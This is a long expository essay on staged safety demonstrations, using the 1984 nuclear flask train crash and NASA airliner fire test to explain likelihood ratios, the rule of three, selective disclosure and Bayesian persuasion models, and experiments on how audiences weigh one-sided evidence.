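# Staged Safety Demonstrations in Technology Rivalries: What They Prove and Why They Persuade

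## What a staged safety demonstration is and how to weigh one

A staged safety demonstration is a planned public display, put on by a party with a stake in the verdict, to show that a technology is safe or dangerous. Such displays tend to appear when technologies compete for the same market or when a maker faces a suspicious public. Surgeons in the 1840s operated on etherised patients before an audience, opponents of alternating current killed dogs with it in 1888, and developers of artificial intelligence now publish attacks on their own models. In each case, viewers see only one event or a handful, but they mostly want to know how often the technology goes wrong in ordinary use.

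A demonstration's value as evidence is how much it should change the beliefs of someone who knows how the organisers arranged it. This can be much less than it changes an ordinary viewer's beliefs, and is occasionally more. Two filmed crashes from 1984, one British and one American, are useful first examples because both also have extensive written records.

### Two crashes in 1984

Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board ran the power stations of England and Wales and sent spent nuclear fuel by rail, in heavy steel containers called flasks, to Sellafield for reprocessing. Its evidence that a flask would survive an accident came largely from dropping scale models, a practice that had surprised the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. In *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), a brochure and data pack for invited guests, the board said that MPs, trade unionists and councillors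 had pressed it to act because the public did not understand how good its safety record was.

On 17 July 1984, on a test track at Old Dalby in Leicestershire, the board ran an unmanned 140-tonne locomotive with three coaches into a 48-tonne flask at about 100 miles per hour. Water and steel bars stood in for the fuel. The flask lay across the rails on a derailed wagon with its lid towards the train, so that the locomotive would hit the joint between lid and body, which was the weakest point according to The Railway Magazine's *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train*. The crash wrecked the locomotive and threw the flask 55 metres, but the flask's seal held. Tso, Vince and Young (2007), in *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today*, put the loss of internal pressure at about 0.3% of the starting value. The gauge could barely register a loss that small, which would correspond to at most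 half a litre of water.

Sir Walter Marshall, the board's chairman, spoke on camera straight afterwards. *On July 17, 1984, Millions Of People Tuned In* (Felton, 2026) quotes an interview in which he called the flasks "ultra, ultra safe" and said nobody need worry at all about the transport of spent fuel. *Crash!* (Collins and Pinch, 2002) also records him saying that if the demonstration did not persuade people, "they're not going to be convinced by anything".

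The American crash took place on 1 December at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Airline passengers often survived the impact of a crash and then died in the fuel fire. Quartz's *NASA made airliners safer by blowing one up in 1984* traces the programme, which Congress approved in 1980, to this problem. When a wing tank tears open at speed, the rushing air breaks the fuel into a fine mist that ignites very easily. A polymer additive called FM-9 made the fuel resist misting. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air-safety regulator, hoped to make airlines use the treated fuel, known as antimisting kerosene. The FAA and the space agency NASA filled an old Boeing 720 with it and planned to land the aircraft by remote control, wheels up and wings level, onto steel blades that would slit the wing tanks.

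According to the FAA's *Summary Report--Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration Program* (1987), the team flew 14 flights with a crew aboard and made 69 practice approaches before the test. Even so, the left outer engine touched the ground about 410 feet short of the target, with the nose swung 13 degrees to the left. The aircraft yawed further as it slid, and one of the blades went into the right inner engine. Fire broke out a tenth of a second later and spread over the fuselage. Firefighters needed more than an hour to put it out completely.

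Anyone watching saw the supposedly safe fuel burn, and the FAA gave up its plan to require it. Specialists were much less sure what the test had shown. The FAA explained that the blade had created a fierce ignition source where the fuel was escaping, and that the skewed engine had then sheltered the fuel from the airflow, keeping it over the flames. It also judged that the additive had given limited but "still significant" protection, since the blaze around the fuselage died down after about nine seconds. Two accounts by NASA employees differ. *Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration* (Hayduk, 1986) reports that researchers generally considered the crash "unrepresentative" of the survivable accidents in which the additive would help. NASA's later fact sheet, *Controlled Impact Demonstration* (2009), states without qualification that the treated fuel was ineffective in reducing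 the spread or intensity of the fire.

### Experiment and demonstration

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, used the pair to distinguish experiments from demonstrations, which look identical on television. In an experiment, the outcome is uncertain, and people who understand the apparatus can keep arguing about what the result means. The organisers of a demonstration already expect the outcome because they did their learning in private, and they stage the event to convince an audience. Collins warns against giving a demonstration the authority of an experiment.

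The board itself described the flask crash as a demonstration, telling its guests that the event was "not essentially a scientific or engineering exercise". The data pack that guests received on the day gave a timeline of the coming collision in fractions of a second, with the force on the flask peaking at one-twentieth of a second. Four months earlier the board had publicly dropped a full-size flask nine metres onto an unyielding steel anvil, and it had calculated that the train would hit with only about half the force of that drop. *Britain Deliberately Crashed a Train Into a Nuclear Flask at 100 MPH*, by Learn, reports that the crash used the same flask with a new lid. Afterwards the board printed a booklet of photographs called "The CEGB Proves its Point". Garside, in *Operation Smash Hit!*, describes finding the booklet in the National Railway Museum's archive.

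This does not make the crash dishonest, but it does mean that engineers could learn more from it than people who saw only the film. The flask carried 24 channels of recording equipment and the board had committed itself to numerical predictions beforehand, neither of which was visible in the film. Tso and colleagues give the measured peak force as 29 meganewtons, about 40% of the 75 in the drop test, so the prediction of "about half" held up reasonably well. That agreement is a reason to put more trust in the board's calculations and model tests for crashes that nobody has staged.

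The airliner test moved the other way. It had the word "demonstration" in its title, the FAA had promised Congress a date years ahead, and it was heavily rehearsed. Then the aircraft missed its landing target and the event became an experiment, with an uncertain and disputed result. The additive's backers may well have been right that the crash was a poor test, but it is hard to imagine them insisting that the result did not count if the fuel had stayed unlit in the same botched landing. We can judge their objection without relying on their good faith, because the FAA had written down its requirements before the flight. It allowed the aircraft to land up to 125 feet short, and the aircraft landed several hundred feet short.

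### What critics said about the flask crash, and what the board could answer

Most of the awkward facts about Old Dalby are in the board's own papers. The flask was unused and of a new design, forged from a single block of steel, that the board was just starting to introduce to replace its older flasks. Technicians had removed the brakes and wheel assemblies from the wagon beneath it, and a sceptic could ask whether an intact wagon would have dug into the ground and held the flask in place during the impact. The three coaches made the train look like an ordinary passenger service but did not make the test more severe, because the force on the flask would peak before they could add to it.

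The board answered these objections. It used an unused flask because the workshops that prepared it had no licence to handle radioactive equipment. Its calculations indicated that the wagon lengthened the collision slightly and hardly altered the peak force. A locomotive absorbs energy as it crumples, whereas the steel anvil in the drop test did not give at all. The drop test was therefore more severe, though less dramatic, and film of a locomotive crumpling is a poor guide to how hard it hit. The board's best argument is that if the flask had already survived more than twice the force in the drop test, objections about the wagon are unlikely to matter.

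The reply is weaker on fire. The fullest statement of the case against the flasks came later, in *Risks and Hazards Arising in the Transportation of Irradiated Fuel* (2006), a review that the consulting engineer John Large wrote for Greenpeace UK. Large argued that the international tests do not cover the worst accidents, that designers can build a flask to pass the particular test, and that a long tunnel fire is the most direct route to a release. The standard fire test lasts 30 minutes at 800°C. In December 1984, five months after the train crash, a petrol train caught fire in the Summit tunnel near Manchester and burned for days. The board's evidence on fire consisted of calculations and laboratory tests on the seals, and the collision at Old Dalby added nothing to it.

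A long record of safe journeys is evidence about future safety, and simple arithmetic shows how strong that evidence is. Large dismissed the board's record too quickly when he wrote that an excellent past does not foretell the future.

### One clean run, and three thousand

The basic tool for weighing a demonstration is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A viewer multiplies the odds she gave the claim beforehand by this ratio to get her new odds, so a result with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's odds.

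Suppose a machine's maker says it fails once in 100,000 runs, and a critic says it fails once in 1,000. The maker invites the press and performs one run without mishap. The probability of a clean run is 0.99999 if the maker is right and 0.999 if the critic is right. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.001, so the press has learned almost nothing about who is right. More clean runs would favor the maker's figure, but the evidence would build slowly. The last column below assumes a viewer who initially thought the two figures equally likely.

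| Clean runs in a row | Probability if it fails 1 in 1,000 | Probability if it fails 1 in 100,000 | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the maker's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.999% | 1.001 | 50.02% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.9% | 1.10 | 52.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 99.0% | 2.69 | 72.9% |
| 3,000 | 5.0% | 97.0% | 19.5 | 95.1% |

The likelihood ratio depends on which claim is being tested, which explains how Marshall and his critics could argue without addressing the same claim. Suppose a viewer believed that any fast train would split a flask open. On that belief, the flask at Old Dalby had almost no chance of surviving, so the crash gave a huge likelihood ratio against it, and she was right to drop it. Now suppose she was worried about fires or older flasks instead. The ratio for that worry is 1, because a flask of the new type would have survived the train whether or not the worry was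 justified. When Marshall said that people should not worry "at all", he assumed that the crash should reassure the second viewer as much as the first.

The table treats each run as an independent random trial, which suits a surgical operation or a car journey, where the patient or the traffic is different every time. It suits a block of forged steel less well, because steel hit twice in the same way will do nearly the same thing, so one well-measured blow can establish what happens under that blow. The chance lies in what sort of accident occurs, and a demonstration leaves this out when the organisers choose the accident.

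### The rule of three

A related question is what failure rate a spotless record can exclude. Let the failure rate be p and let the runs be independent of each other. The probability that n runs all go well is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest rate that remains plausible, look for the p at which such a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and p is about 3/n. So if n independent trials produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three.

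The approximation breaks down for a single trial, where the exact calculation sets 1 − p equal to 0.05 and gives p = 0.95. At the usual confidence level, one clean run therefore excludes only machines that fail more than 95% of the time.

The board's brochure cited more than 7,000 flask journeys since 1962 with no accident that released radioactivity. Under the rule, that record alone could not exclude a release rate of three in 7,000, or roughly one in 2,300 journeys. At the 500 journeys a year the board was then running, that would mean a release about every five years. The same brochure put the probability of a serious accident to a flask at "one in ten million years". That figure may well have been sound, but it cannot have come from counting journeys, and 7,000 journeys without a release provide almost no check on it.

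The record has grown since then. Felton quotes a transport specialist at Nuclear Waste Services, the British public body for waste disposal, who said that nuclear transport had gone without a single major safety incident since the 1960s and that about 1,500 containers a year moved by rail. A generous count, treating all of them as flask journeys for forty years, gives 60,000 journeys. That puts the upper limit at one release in 20,000 journeys, or about one every thirteen years at that rate of traffic. Large was therefore wrong to dismiss the record, but the board would have been equally wrong to rely on it alone. Establishing a very low failure rate requires reasoning from the engineering, and the result depends on how good the engineering model is.

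### Rehearsals that nobody sees

The arithmetic so far assumes that the audience sees every run. Suppose instead that a feat works one time in five, and that its inventor films ten private attempts and shows the public only a success. The probability that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the inventor has about an 89% chance of getting at least one success to show.

A good machine, by comparison, might work 99 times in 100. If both machines had to perform once, at an announced time, the good one would be about 5 times as likely to succeed (0.99 against 0.2). With ten hidden attempts each, the good machine would almost certainly yield a successful film, but the bad one would yield one 89% of the time, so the ratio would fall to about 1.1. The footage may be identical in both cases, so viewers can't tell from it how likely a bad machine was to produce it.

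A live event on a fixed date removes most of this problem, and the flask crash deserves credit for being one. More than 300 reporters and photographers and seven television crews were present, and Tso and colleagues wrote that "everything needed to work first time". The board rehearsed by firing quarter-scale vehicles at quarter-scale flasks, but it told its guests so and included some of the less flattering details. The flask stayed watertight in every model test, but in most of them the lifting lug on the lid sheared off, and in some a lid bolt lost its head. Rehearsals like these add to the evidence because the audience hears about all of them. The harm comes from selective disclosure, which means showing only the favourable results. A separate theory covers how an audience should respond when it suspects this.

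But announcing the date does not stop an organiser from choosing a trial they know the product will pass, then holding it once, live and in public.

### What can happen and how often it happens

An existence claim is a claim that something can happen, and one genuine instance proves it. A frequency claim is about how often it happens, and requires both a count of failures and the exposure, meaning the number of occasions on which a failure could have occurred, such as operations, miles or conversations.

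People who stage a display to show that a technology is dangerous are often claiming only that it can cause harm, which a single case can prove. A claim that it is safe nearly always means that harm is rare, since very little is incapable of failing. The side trying to frighten people therefore has the easier job. The 1888 demonstrations on dogs showed that alternating current could kill a dog, but not how often it would kill people in houses with ordinary wiring or how direct current compared. No single display could have proved that deaths from alternating current would be rare.

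In the example above, one clean run favoured the maker over the critic by a likelihood ratio of 1.001, while one failure favours the critic by 0.001 to 0.00001, or 100 to 1. A single accident can therefore be quite strong evidence about how often accidents happen when somebody has claimed that they almost never do.

The burning airliner, then, was evidence of more than the fact that treated fuel can burn. Suppose the backers had claimed that the additive would prevent a serious fire in 95% of survivable crashes, and a doubter thought 50%. One serious fire favours the doubter by ten to one, but only if this crash was representative of survivable crashes, which the specialists disputed. The FAA claimed only that conditions exist in which the additive is not enough to prevent a fire after a crash, and it described one set of them. Going further would have required estimating how common those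 conditions are. The FAA and its partners had records to work from, since in planning the flight they had reviewed 933 airliner accidents from 1959 to 1979 and identified 175 as survivable. Counting how many of those 175 involved an engine torn apart beside a ruptured tank would have given better evidence of the additive's prospects than the film did.

### From the film to ordinary use

To conclude from a demonstration that a technology is safe, a viewer has to infer that the event was what it appeared to be, that it reveals something lasting about the object shown, that other objects of the same kind would behave likewise, and that the conditions resembled those in which people will use the technology. The last two inferences concern representativeness, which is how closely the object and conditions on display match those in ordinary use. Uncertainty accumulates with each inference, so someone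 who is 90% sure of each one, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be about 66% sure of the conclusion.

Even the first inference can be wrong when the organiser is honest and the cameras are good. Only some of what burned in the airliner crash was the antimisting kerosene that viewers thought they were watching. Treated fuel clogs jet engines, so each engine had a device called a degrader that turned the fuel back into something close to ordinary kerosene just before use. The blade cut the lines there, and the fire began with degraded fuel, lubricating oil and hydraulic fluid.

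Nobody seriously disputes that the demonstration was genuine or that the flask was strong, but it is less clear what it shows about other flasks. Britain's later advanced gas-cooled reactors used a flask that looks similar from outside, but Large gives its structural steel as 90 millimetres thick, against 280 or more for the flask at Old Dalby. Lead shielding and an impact-absorbing frame make up some of the difference. A Greenpeace briefing, *Nuclear waste trains*, also reported that a type of flask in regular use failed three drop tests in a row in 1998. Greenpeace has a stake in the verdict, and failing a drop test is far from releasing radioactivity on a railway. Still, if the report is right, nobody could have predicted those failures from the 1984 film, and Marshall had spoken of "these flasks" without saying which ones he meant.

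Regulators face the same trouble in their routine work, even with no audience to impress. *Epistemological Chicken*, an essay by the sociologist John Downer, describes how manufacturers certify a jet engine against bird strikes by launching a dead four-pound bird into the running engine, then a volley of eight smaller birds, then sixteen smaller still. Passing shows that the engine can withstand those birds at that speed, but predicting whether it would survive a flock of geese in flight also requires judgements about the geese.

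To assess the risk in ordinary use of the flasks, the board's engineers surveyed 1,535 kilometres of the routes for things a flask might hit or fall from. Greenpeace objects that a nine-metre drop is a feeble test when trains cross viaducts 25 metres high. Of the 77 bridges the engineers visited, 55 were indeed higher than nine metres, and the tallest stood 50 metres above the lowest ground. The engineers argued that severe accidents would be rare. By multiplying the chances of each step in an accident, they estimated the chance of a fall of more than 20 metres onto rock at one in a hundred million per year, and the frequency of a collision as severe as the staged one at once in 75,000 years.

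Estimates like these depend on the accuracy of each part. In one worked example, Tso and colleagues multiply 0.11 by 0.44 by 0.5 and give the answer as 0.011, when it is 0.024. Even if that error ran through the whole calculation, the collision would still be expected only once in tens of thousands of years, so the board's case would hold. Readers can check the arithmetic in a written estimate but not in a film, which is mostly what the public got. Years later, a London Assembly committee was still calling for an accident risk assessment of the flask trains and suggesting a joint study that all interested parties could trust.

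## What theory predicts when an interested party chooses what to show

An audience that suspects selective disclosure can still learn something from what the organiser left out. How much it can learn depends on what it knows about the evidence the organiser could have shown. Economists have modelled this problem since about 1980. Most had salesmen in mind, but Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) begins with an investor watching a firm's "impressive demonstration of its new technology".

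The audiences in these models reason perfectly and know that the organiser wants to persuade them. Real audiences fall well short of that, but the assumption is useful because persuasion that works on a perfect reasoner does not depend on anyone making a mistake.

### Why silence should count against a seller

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling apples in closed boxes, each holding anywhere from 0 to 100. The seller knows the number, and buyers know that he knows it. He may stay silent but may not lie. A seller with 100 apples gains by saying so, so buyers can infer that a silent seller has at most 99. A seller with 99 then gains by speaking up, and the same reasoning applies to each lower number. Buyers should therefore assume that a silent seller's box is empty rather than average, and that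 a seller who says "at least six apples" has exactly six.

This result does not depend on competition. Grossman modeled a single seller who would never deal with the same customers again, because that seller has the most to gain from misleading them. If the argument holds, a law requiring disclosure adds little to a law against lying.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but cannot falsify it. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything missing is as bad as it could be, so the salesman's best reply is to show everything.

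Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to see only a few of the salesman's observations. The salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst she saw. Suppose a carmaker has run twelve crash tests and a broadcaster has time to show three. Viewers who know that twelve were run should pay most attention to the least impressive of the three clips, because they can infer that the other nine results were no better.

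All this requires evidence that is easy to communicate, that the audience can check, and that the audience knows exists. As Milgrom put it, the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Someone watching a film would find that hard to do.

### When the audience cannot tell whether evidence exists

Milgrom suggested relaxing that last assumption by assuming the buyer cannot verify how much data there is, but did not pursue the idea. Dye (1985) studied a similar problem in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Managers often withhold forecasts that would move their company's share price without affecting its earnings, and Dye asked why shareholders allow this. One of the paper's explanations is that shareholders cannot be sure the manager has a forecast.

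The apple boxes show how this works. Suppose every number of apples is equally likely, and the seller has counted them with probability q. Sellers who find fewer than some number t stay silent, and so do all the sellers who never counted. Boxes from the second group hold 50 apples on average, while boxes from the first hold t/2. A seller who finds exactly t must be indifferent between speaking and keeping quiet, so the average over all silent boxes has to equal t:

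[(1 − q) × 50 + q × (t/100) × (t/2)] ÷ [(1 − q) + q × (t/100)] = t

| Chance that the seller has counted | Sellers stay silent below | What buyers assume a silent box holds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 apples | 41 apples |
| 90% | 24 apples | 24 apples |
| 99% | 9 apples | 9 apples |
| 100% | 0 apples | 0 apples |

Buyers' estimates are right on average, but when half of all sellers have not counted their apples, a seller who has counted only five can stay silent and be treated as if he had 41. Even if buyers see just a 1% chance that a seller has not counted, those with the fewest apples still benefit from silence. Similarly, buyers cannot distinguish a maker that has never tested its product in a tunnel fire from one that ran the test and disliked the result.

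In the model, whether someone has evidence is a matter of luck, but a maker decides which tests to run. If outsiders can't see his tests, he can test freely and hide the failures, but if he fears that a court may one day examine his files, he may prefer not to test at all.

Doubt about whether a manager is informed can even raise his company's share price above the cash that investors should expect from the shares, according to a model in *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023). When everyone knows that he is informed but disclosure is costly, the shares trade at a discount.

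An audience benefits from knowing which tests took place, even if it does not see the results. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* shows that managers withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. A public register of safety tests would therefore put pressure on makers to publish their results, because withholding the result of a registered test would look bad.

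### A test with published rules can still favour its designer

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, model persuasion without concealment. An interested party designs a test, and the audience learns both the design and the result, whatever it is. Their example is a prosecutor who must report everything his investigation finds to a judge. The numbers in that example also work for a maker and his buyers.

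Suppose that everyone puts the chance that a product is safe at 0.3, and that buyers will approve it once they think the chance is at least 0.5. With no test, they always refuse. With a perfect test, they approve 30% of the time. The maker can do better with a test that passes every safe product and three-sevenths of the unsafe ones. This is what happens to 1,000 such products:

| | Pass | Fail |
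|---|---|---|
| 300 safe products | 300 | 0 |
| 700 unsafe products | 300 | 400 |

Half the products that pass are safe, which is just enough for buyers to approve them. (The model assumes that buyers approve when the odds are even, but a test that passed slightly fewer unsafe products would tip the odds toward safe.) In the terms of the previous section, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which raises the odds that a product is safe from 3 to 7 to even. Buyers approve 60% of all products even though they know that only 30% are safe and fully understand the test and the maker's motives.

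The test benefits only the maker. If buyers refused every product, they would be right about 700 in 1,000. With the test, they correctly approve 300 and refuse 400, so they are still right about 700.

A maker can build such a test by choosing which hazard to stage. Suppose that four in seven unsafe flasks would break open in a collision, and the other three would fail only in a long fire. A staged collision then passes every safe flask and three in seven unsafe ones. Even if the maker publishes the protocol, invites the press and states plainly that the test does not cover fire, rational buyers will approve his flasks twice as often as they would after a test that covered both hazards. The crash at Old Dalby also left out fire, though that does not mean the Central Electricity Generating Board expected a fire test to go badly.

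The maker gains because buyers start out refusing, so a failed test leaves him no worse off. If they had started out 60% sure the product was safe, they would already be approving it, and he would do best not to stage a test. The model therefore predicts safety displays from makers whom the public distrusts. By the same logic, displays of danger should come from opponents of products that the public already accepts.

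How much harm this does depends heavily on the buyers' standard. A 50% chance of safety is a very low bar for a nuclear flask or an aircraft. Repeating the calculation with stricter buyers gives:

| Chance of safety that buyers require | Unsafe products that the maker's best test passes | Products that buyers approve | Unsafe share of approved products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.9% | 60% | 50% |
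| 75% | 14.3% | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | 4.8% | 33.3% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 30.3% | 1% |

If buyers insist on 99% certainty, the maker has to stage an almost perfect test, even though he designs it entirely in his own interest.

This prediction depends mainly on the assumption that the maker cannot hide or alter the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think the assumption fairly describes public taste tests, trial versions of software, and clinical trials whose sponsors must register the design before enrolling anyone. It poorly describes a film released after the event. They also prove that no other way of communicating with the same audience would serve the maker better on average, so makers in this position can win approval more than 60 per cent of the time only if their audiences make mistakes.

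Persuasion also weakens when the maker might have interfered with the result. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies this with a policy maker who wants a firm to invest and a central bank that issues the official report. The weaker the bank, the less its reports persuade. Suppose that in the safety example there is a 10% chance that the maker can turn a fail into a pass. Then about 49% of unsafe products pass, and buyers who see a pass are only 47% confident that the product is safe, so they refuse even products that pass. To persuade them, the maker has to design a stricter test that, without interference, passes at most 36.5% of unsafe products. If the chance of interference is above three-sevenths, no test will persuade them. An honest maker therefore has a selfish reason to give the test to someone he cannot influence.

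### Showing the best of several trials

An organiser can also run a fair test several times and show the best result. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) compares a random sample with one of the same size that a researcher has picked from a larger batch for its favourable results. Surprisingly, the picked sample is sometimes better for the person judging it.

Suppose a carmaker measures braking on ten tracks. Each result is the car's true performance plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The carmaker publishes only the best result. On average, that result overstates the car's performance by 1.54 units, but the overstatement is fairly predictable, with a standard deviation of 0.59. A buyer who knows there were ten runs can subtract 1.54 and will usually get a more accurate estimate than she would from one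 run chosen at random.

This works because extreme values are rare under a bell curve, so the best of ten runs tends to fall within a narrow range. It fails when errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail and a sharp lower limit. The best results are then widely scattered, and the buyer never sees the low ones, which would have been the most informative. In the borderline case, the Gumbel distribution, the best of ten has the same spread as a single draw but is shifted upwards. The buyer subtracts the shift and learns exactly as much as she would have from one random run, so the carmaker gains nothing by paying for nine more.

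A researcher who may choose what to report also has more reason to collect data. Di Tillio and colleagues find that someone with the power to forbid selection may therefore do better to allow it.

Safety displays rarely fit the favourable case, because many end in plain success or failure, and hidden attempts can make a single success almost worthless as evidence. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, analyse a two-outcome model and find that a demanding evaluator is worse off when the researcher chooses favourable subjects or reports only favourable experiments. She can be better off when he uses private knowledge to assign subjects to the treatment and comparison groups, because this can remove some noise from the comparison.

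By contrast, an evaluator who approves by default and rejects only on strongly bad news benefits when the researcher picks favourable subjects, because a product that fails even under conditions its maker chose is probably bad.

Choosing favourable subjects is common even in careful research. Di Tillio and colleagues cite Allcott's study of 111 randomised trials of an energy-saving programme at American utilities. The early trials tended to take place where the programme worked best, and the savings shrank at later sites. Although the trials included more than eight million people in total, they did not yield a reliable national estimate because the sample was not representative.

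The braking example also assumes the buyer knows there were ten runs. If she thinks there were two, she will subtract only 0.56 and overrate the car by almost a full unit. Uncertainty about the number of hidden runs generally hurts the evaluator, although it does not always eliminate the advantage of selection. Selection can even help an evaluator who doesn't know it happened, provided she was strongly inclined to reject, because it may lead her to accept more additional good products than bad ones. In a laboratory test of the researcher's game, also titled *Persuasion Bias in Science*, the people playing the evaluator departed significantly from the theory, and the researcher always benefited from the ability to manipulate.

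### Whether a rival's display corrects the picture

If one interested party shows only what suits it, an opponent may show the rest. In their slides *Competition in persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica find this hope in American free-speech law, media ownership rules, and courts where two sides argue before a judge.

The argument for competition is strongest when two parties want opposite verdicts on the same product. Every fact either helps or hurts the product, so the maker shows the helpful facts, the opponent shows the rest, and even an audience that takes each display at face value sees everything. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that sufficiently opposed interests can make up for an audience's lack of knowledge and suspicion. Without that opposition, competition is generally not enough to protect a naive or ill-informed audience.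 A sophisticated and well-informed audience may not need competition, since it can learn the truth from a single seller by treating silence as bad news.

Rivals can also force each other to accept a fair test. In a 1662 text, the physician Jan Baptiste van Helmont proposed a contest to doctors who relied on bloodletting. They would divide 200 or 500 poor patients by lot. He would treat his half without bleeding them, his opponents would treat theirs as they liked, and each side would bet 300 florins that it would have fewer funerals. Di Tillio and colleagues see the lots mainly as a way to settle a dispute, since each side would otherwise have wanted the healthier patients. There is no sign that the contest took place.

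Whether rivalry brings out more information also depends on what each party can show. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) finds that the effect of rivalry is ambiguous in general. But if the tests available to each party meet a certain condition, competitors reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. Roughly, whatever the others have revealed, each party must be able to add enough to reach any more informative result it would prefer. In the flask example, an opponent who can run a fire test will run it on every flask that survived the collision, which exposes the 300 unsafe ones and cuts approvals from 60% of flasks to the 30% that are safe.

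An opponent without access to the product cannot stage their own demonstration. Someone who doubts how a flask behaves in a fire can write a critical report, but they need the owner's consent to burn one. A refusal looks suspicious only if the audience is confident that the owner had no other reason to refuse, and the owner may refuse simply because a flask is expensive.

Rivals may also share a weakness. Suppose two carmakers each have 50 customers, both use a battery that can catch fire, and 40 of the 100 customers would give up on cars if they knew. If each maker would lose 20 customers, neither wants to mention the danger, and a maker who filmed the other's car burning would invite questions about his own. Although they compete for customers, both makers want people to keep buying cars. Their silence should end when one of them fixes the battery, or when a competitor outside the car industry,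 such as a train manufacturer, decides to publicize the danger.

In the model in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each seller reveals more about his own product as competitors join, but sellers disclose everything only in the limit, as their number grows to infinity. A rivalry between two firms is far from that limit, even if they watch each other closely.

Fierce opposition between rivals can replace the audience's own suspicion, but the audience must also be able to understand what the rivals show it. People who watched the airliner burn in 1984 could not tell which fuel was burning, so a second film from the additive's supporters would not have helped them. When both sides have dramatic footage that the audience cannot check, the audience may keep believing what it believed before.

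Grossman proposed warranties as a solution for ordinary products whose quality buyers cannot easily assess from the seller's evidence. A patient would need something like four years of medical school to understand a doctor's research on ulcers. A lawyer's record is nearly as hard to assess, but he can offer to charge $10,000 if he wins and $1,000 if he loses, and the client only has to notice whether he won. In Grossman's model, buyers suspect any seller who offers less than a full warranty, so every seller offers one and buyers no longer need to judge quality. The solution assumes that buyers can observe the failure and do not cause it, and that the seller has enough customers for the payouts to average out. These assumptions suit washing machines, but a flaw shared by every vehicle in a fleet, or a single large release of radioactivity, could bring more claims at once than the maker can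 pay.

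## Experiments on how audiences respond to selected evidence

In disclosure theory, buyers treat a missing test result as bad news. Psychologists and economists have tested real people in simplified versions of this situation, where the experimenter knows the right answer and can measure how far off people are. Most of these studies find that people adjust too little for evidence they have not seen. In two of them, a simple prompt to think about the missing evidence removed at least half the error.

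### Trust in small samples

In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) surveyed 84 people at meetings of research psychologists, who use statistics in their work. They asked them to imagine having tested 20 subjects and confirmed their theory with a z-score of 2.23, a result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. The respondents then estimated how likely it was that a second group of ten subjects, analyzed separately, would also give a significant result.

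The median answer was 85%, which is too high. If the real effect is exactly as large as the one measured in the first group, halving the sample divides the expected z-score by the square root of 2, which gives 1.58. The second group needed 1.645, so it was slightly more likely to fall short than to succeed. Tversky and Kahneman put the probability of success at 48%, and only nine of the 84 respondents gave answers between 40% and 60%. The question was hypothetical and there was no reward for a correct answer, but the respondents had strong professional reasons to understand the problem.

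Experiments with paid participants have since found a corresponding error with large samples. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, 2017), participants overestimated how often a short series of coin flips is balanced between heads and tails, and underestimated how often a large sample comes out close to even. If people make both errors when judging safety, they will give too much weight to one film of a crash and too little to thousands of uneventful journeys.

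### Hearing one side and knowing it

An audience usually knows who arranged a display. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether knowing that evidence is one-sided protects people from being swayed by it. They gave 137 students at San Jose State University short accounts of six legal disputes. Some students read both sides' arguments and voted for one side. The others read only one side's arguments, or just the background, and estimated how many of 20 people who had read both sides' arguments had voted for the plaintiff. These students were repeatedly reminded that the 20 people had seen both sides. The missing arguments contained no new facts, so an attentive student could have guessed most of them.

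Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments expected 12.3 of the 20 votes to go to the plaintiff. Those who read only the defendant's expected 9.5, and those who read both expected 11.3. The one-sided readers were also more confident. Each student gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number, and these ranges averaged 10.4 votes wide for one-sided readers and 11.1 for those who read both sides. The difference is small, but one-sided readers should have been less confident, since they had less information and their estimates were no more accurate. Brenner and colleagues argue that confidence depends on how coherent the available information is, and that one side's case is more coherent than two conflicting ones.

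When 203 students watched actors deliver the arguments on video, the gap between the two one-sided groups grew to nearly five votes. But the video used only two of the six cases, and when Stanford students later read those two on paper, the gap was 7.1 votes. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that video misleads people more than print does.

The Stanford study also tested a remedy. Half of its 149 students first had to say whether they expected the unseen side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. In that half the gap was only 2.7 votes. On average they rated the missing arguments as only slightly weaker, which suggests that the other students had mostly not thought about the opposing case, rather than thinking about it and dismissing it.

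The bias was largest where both sides had persuasive arguments and the fully informed readers were evenly split. Many technology rivalries are like this, at least early on.

### Silence, and numbers that never appear

Brenner's students saw a side chosen at random. An audience should be warier when the person holding the evidence chooses what to show. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a game similar to Grossman's apple boxes. A sender with private information could reveal it to a receiver or stay silent. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence.

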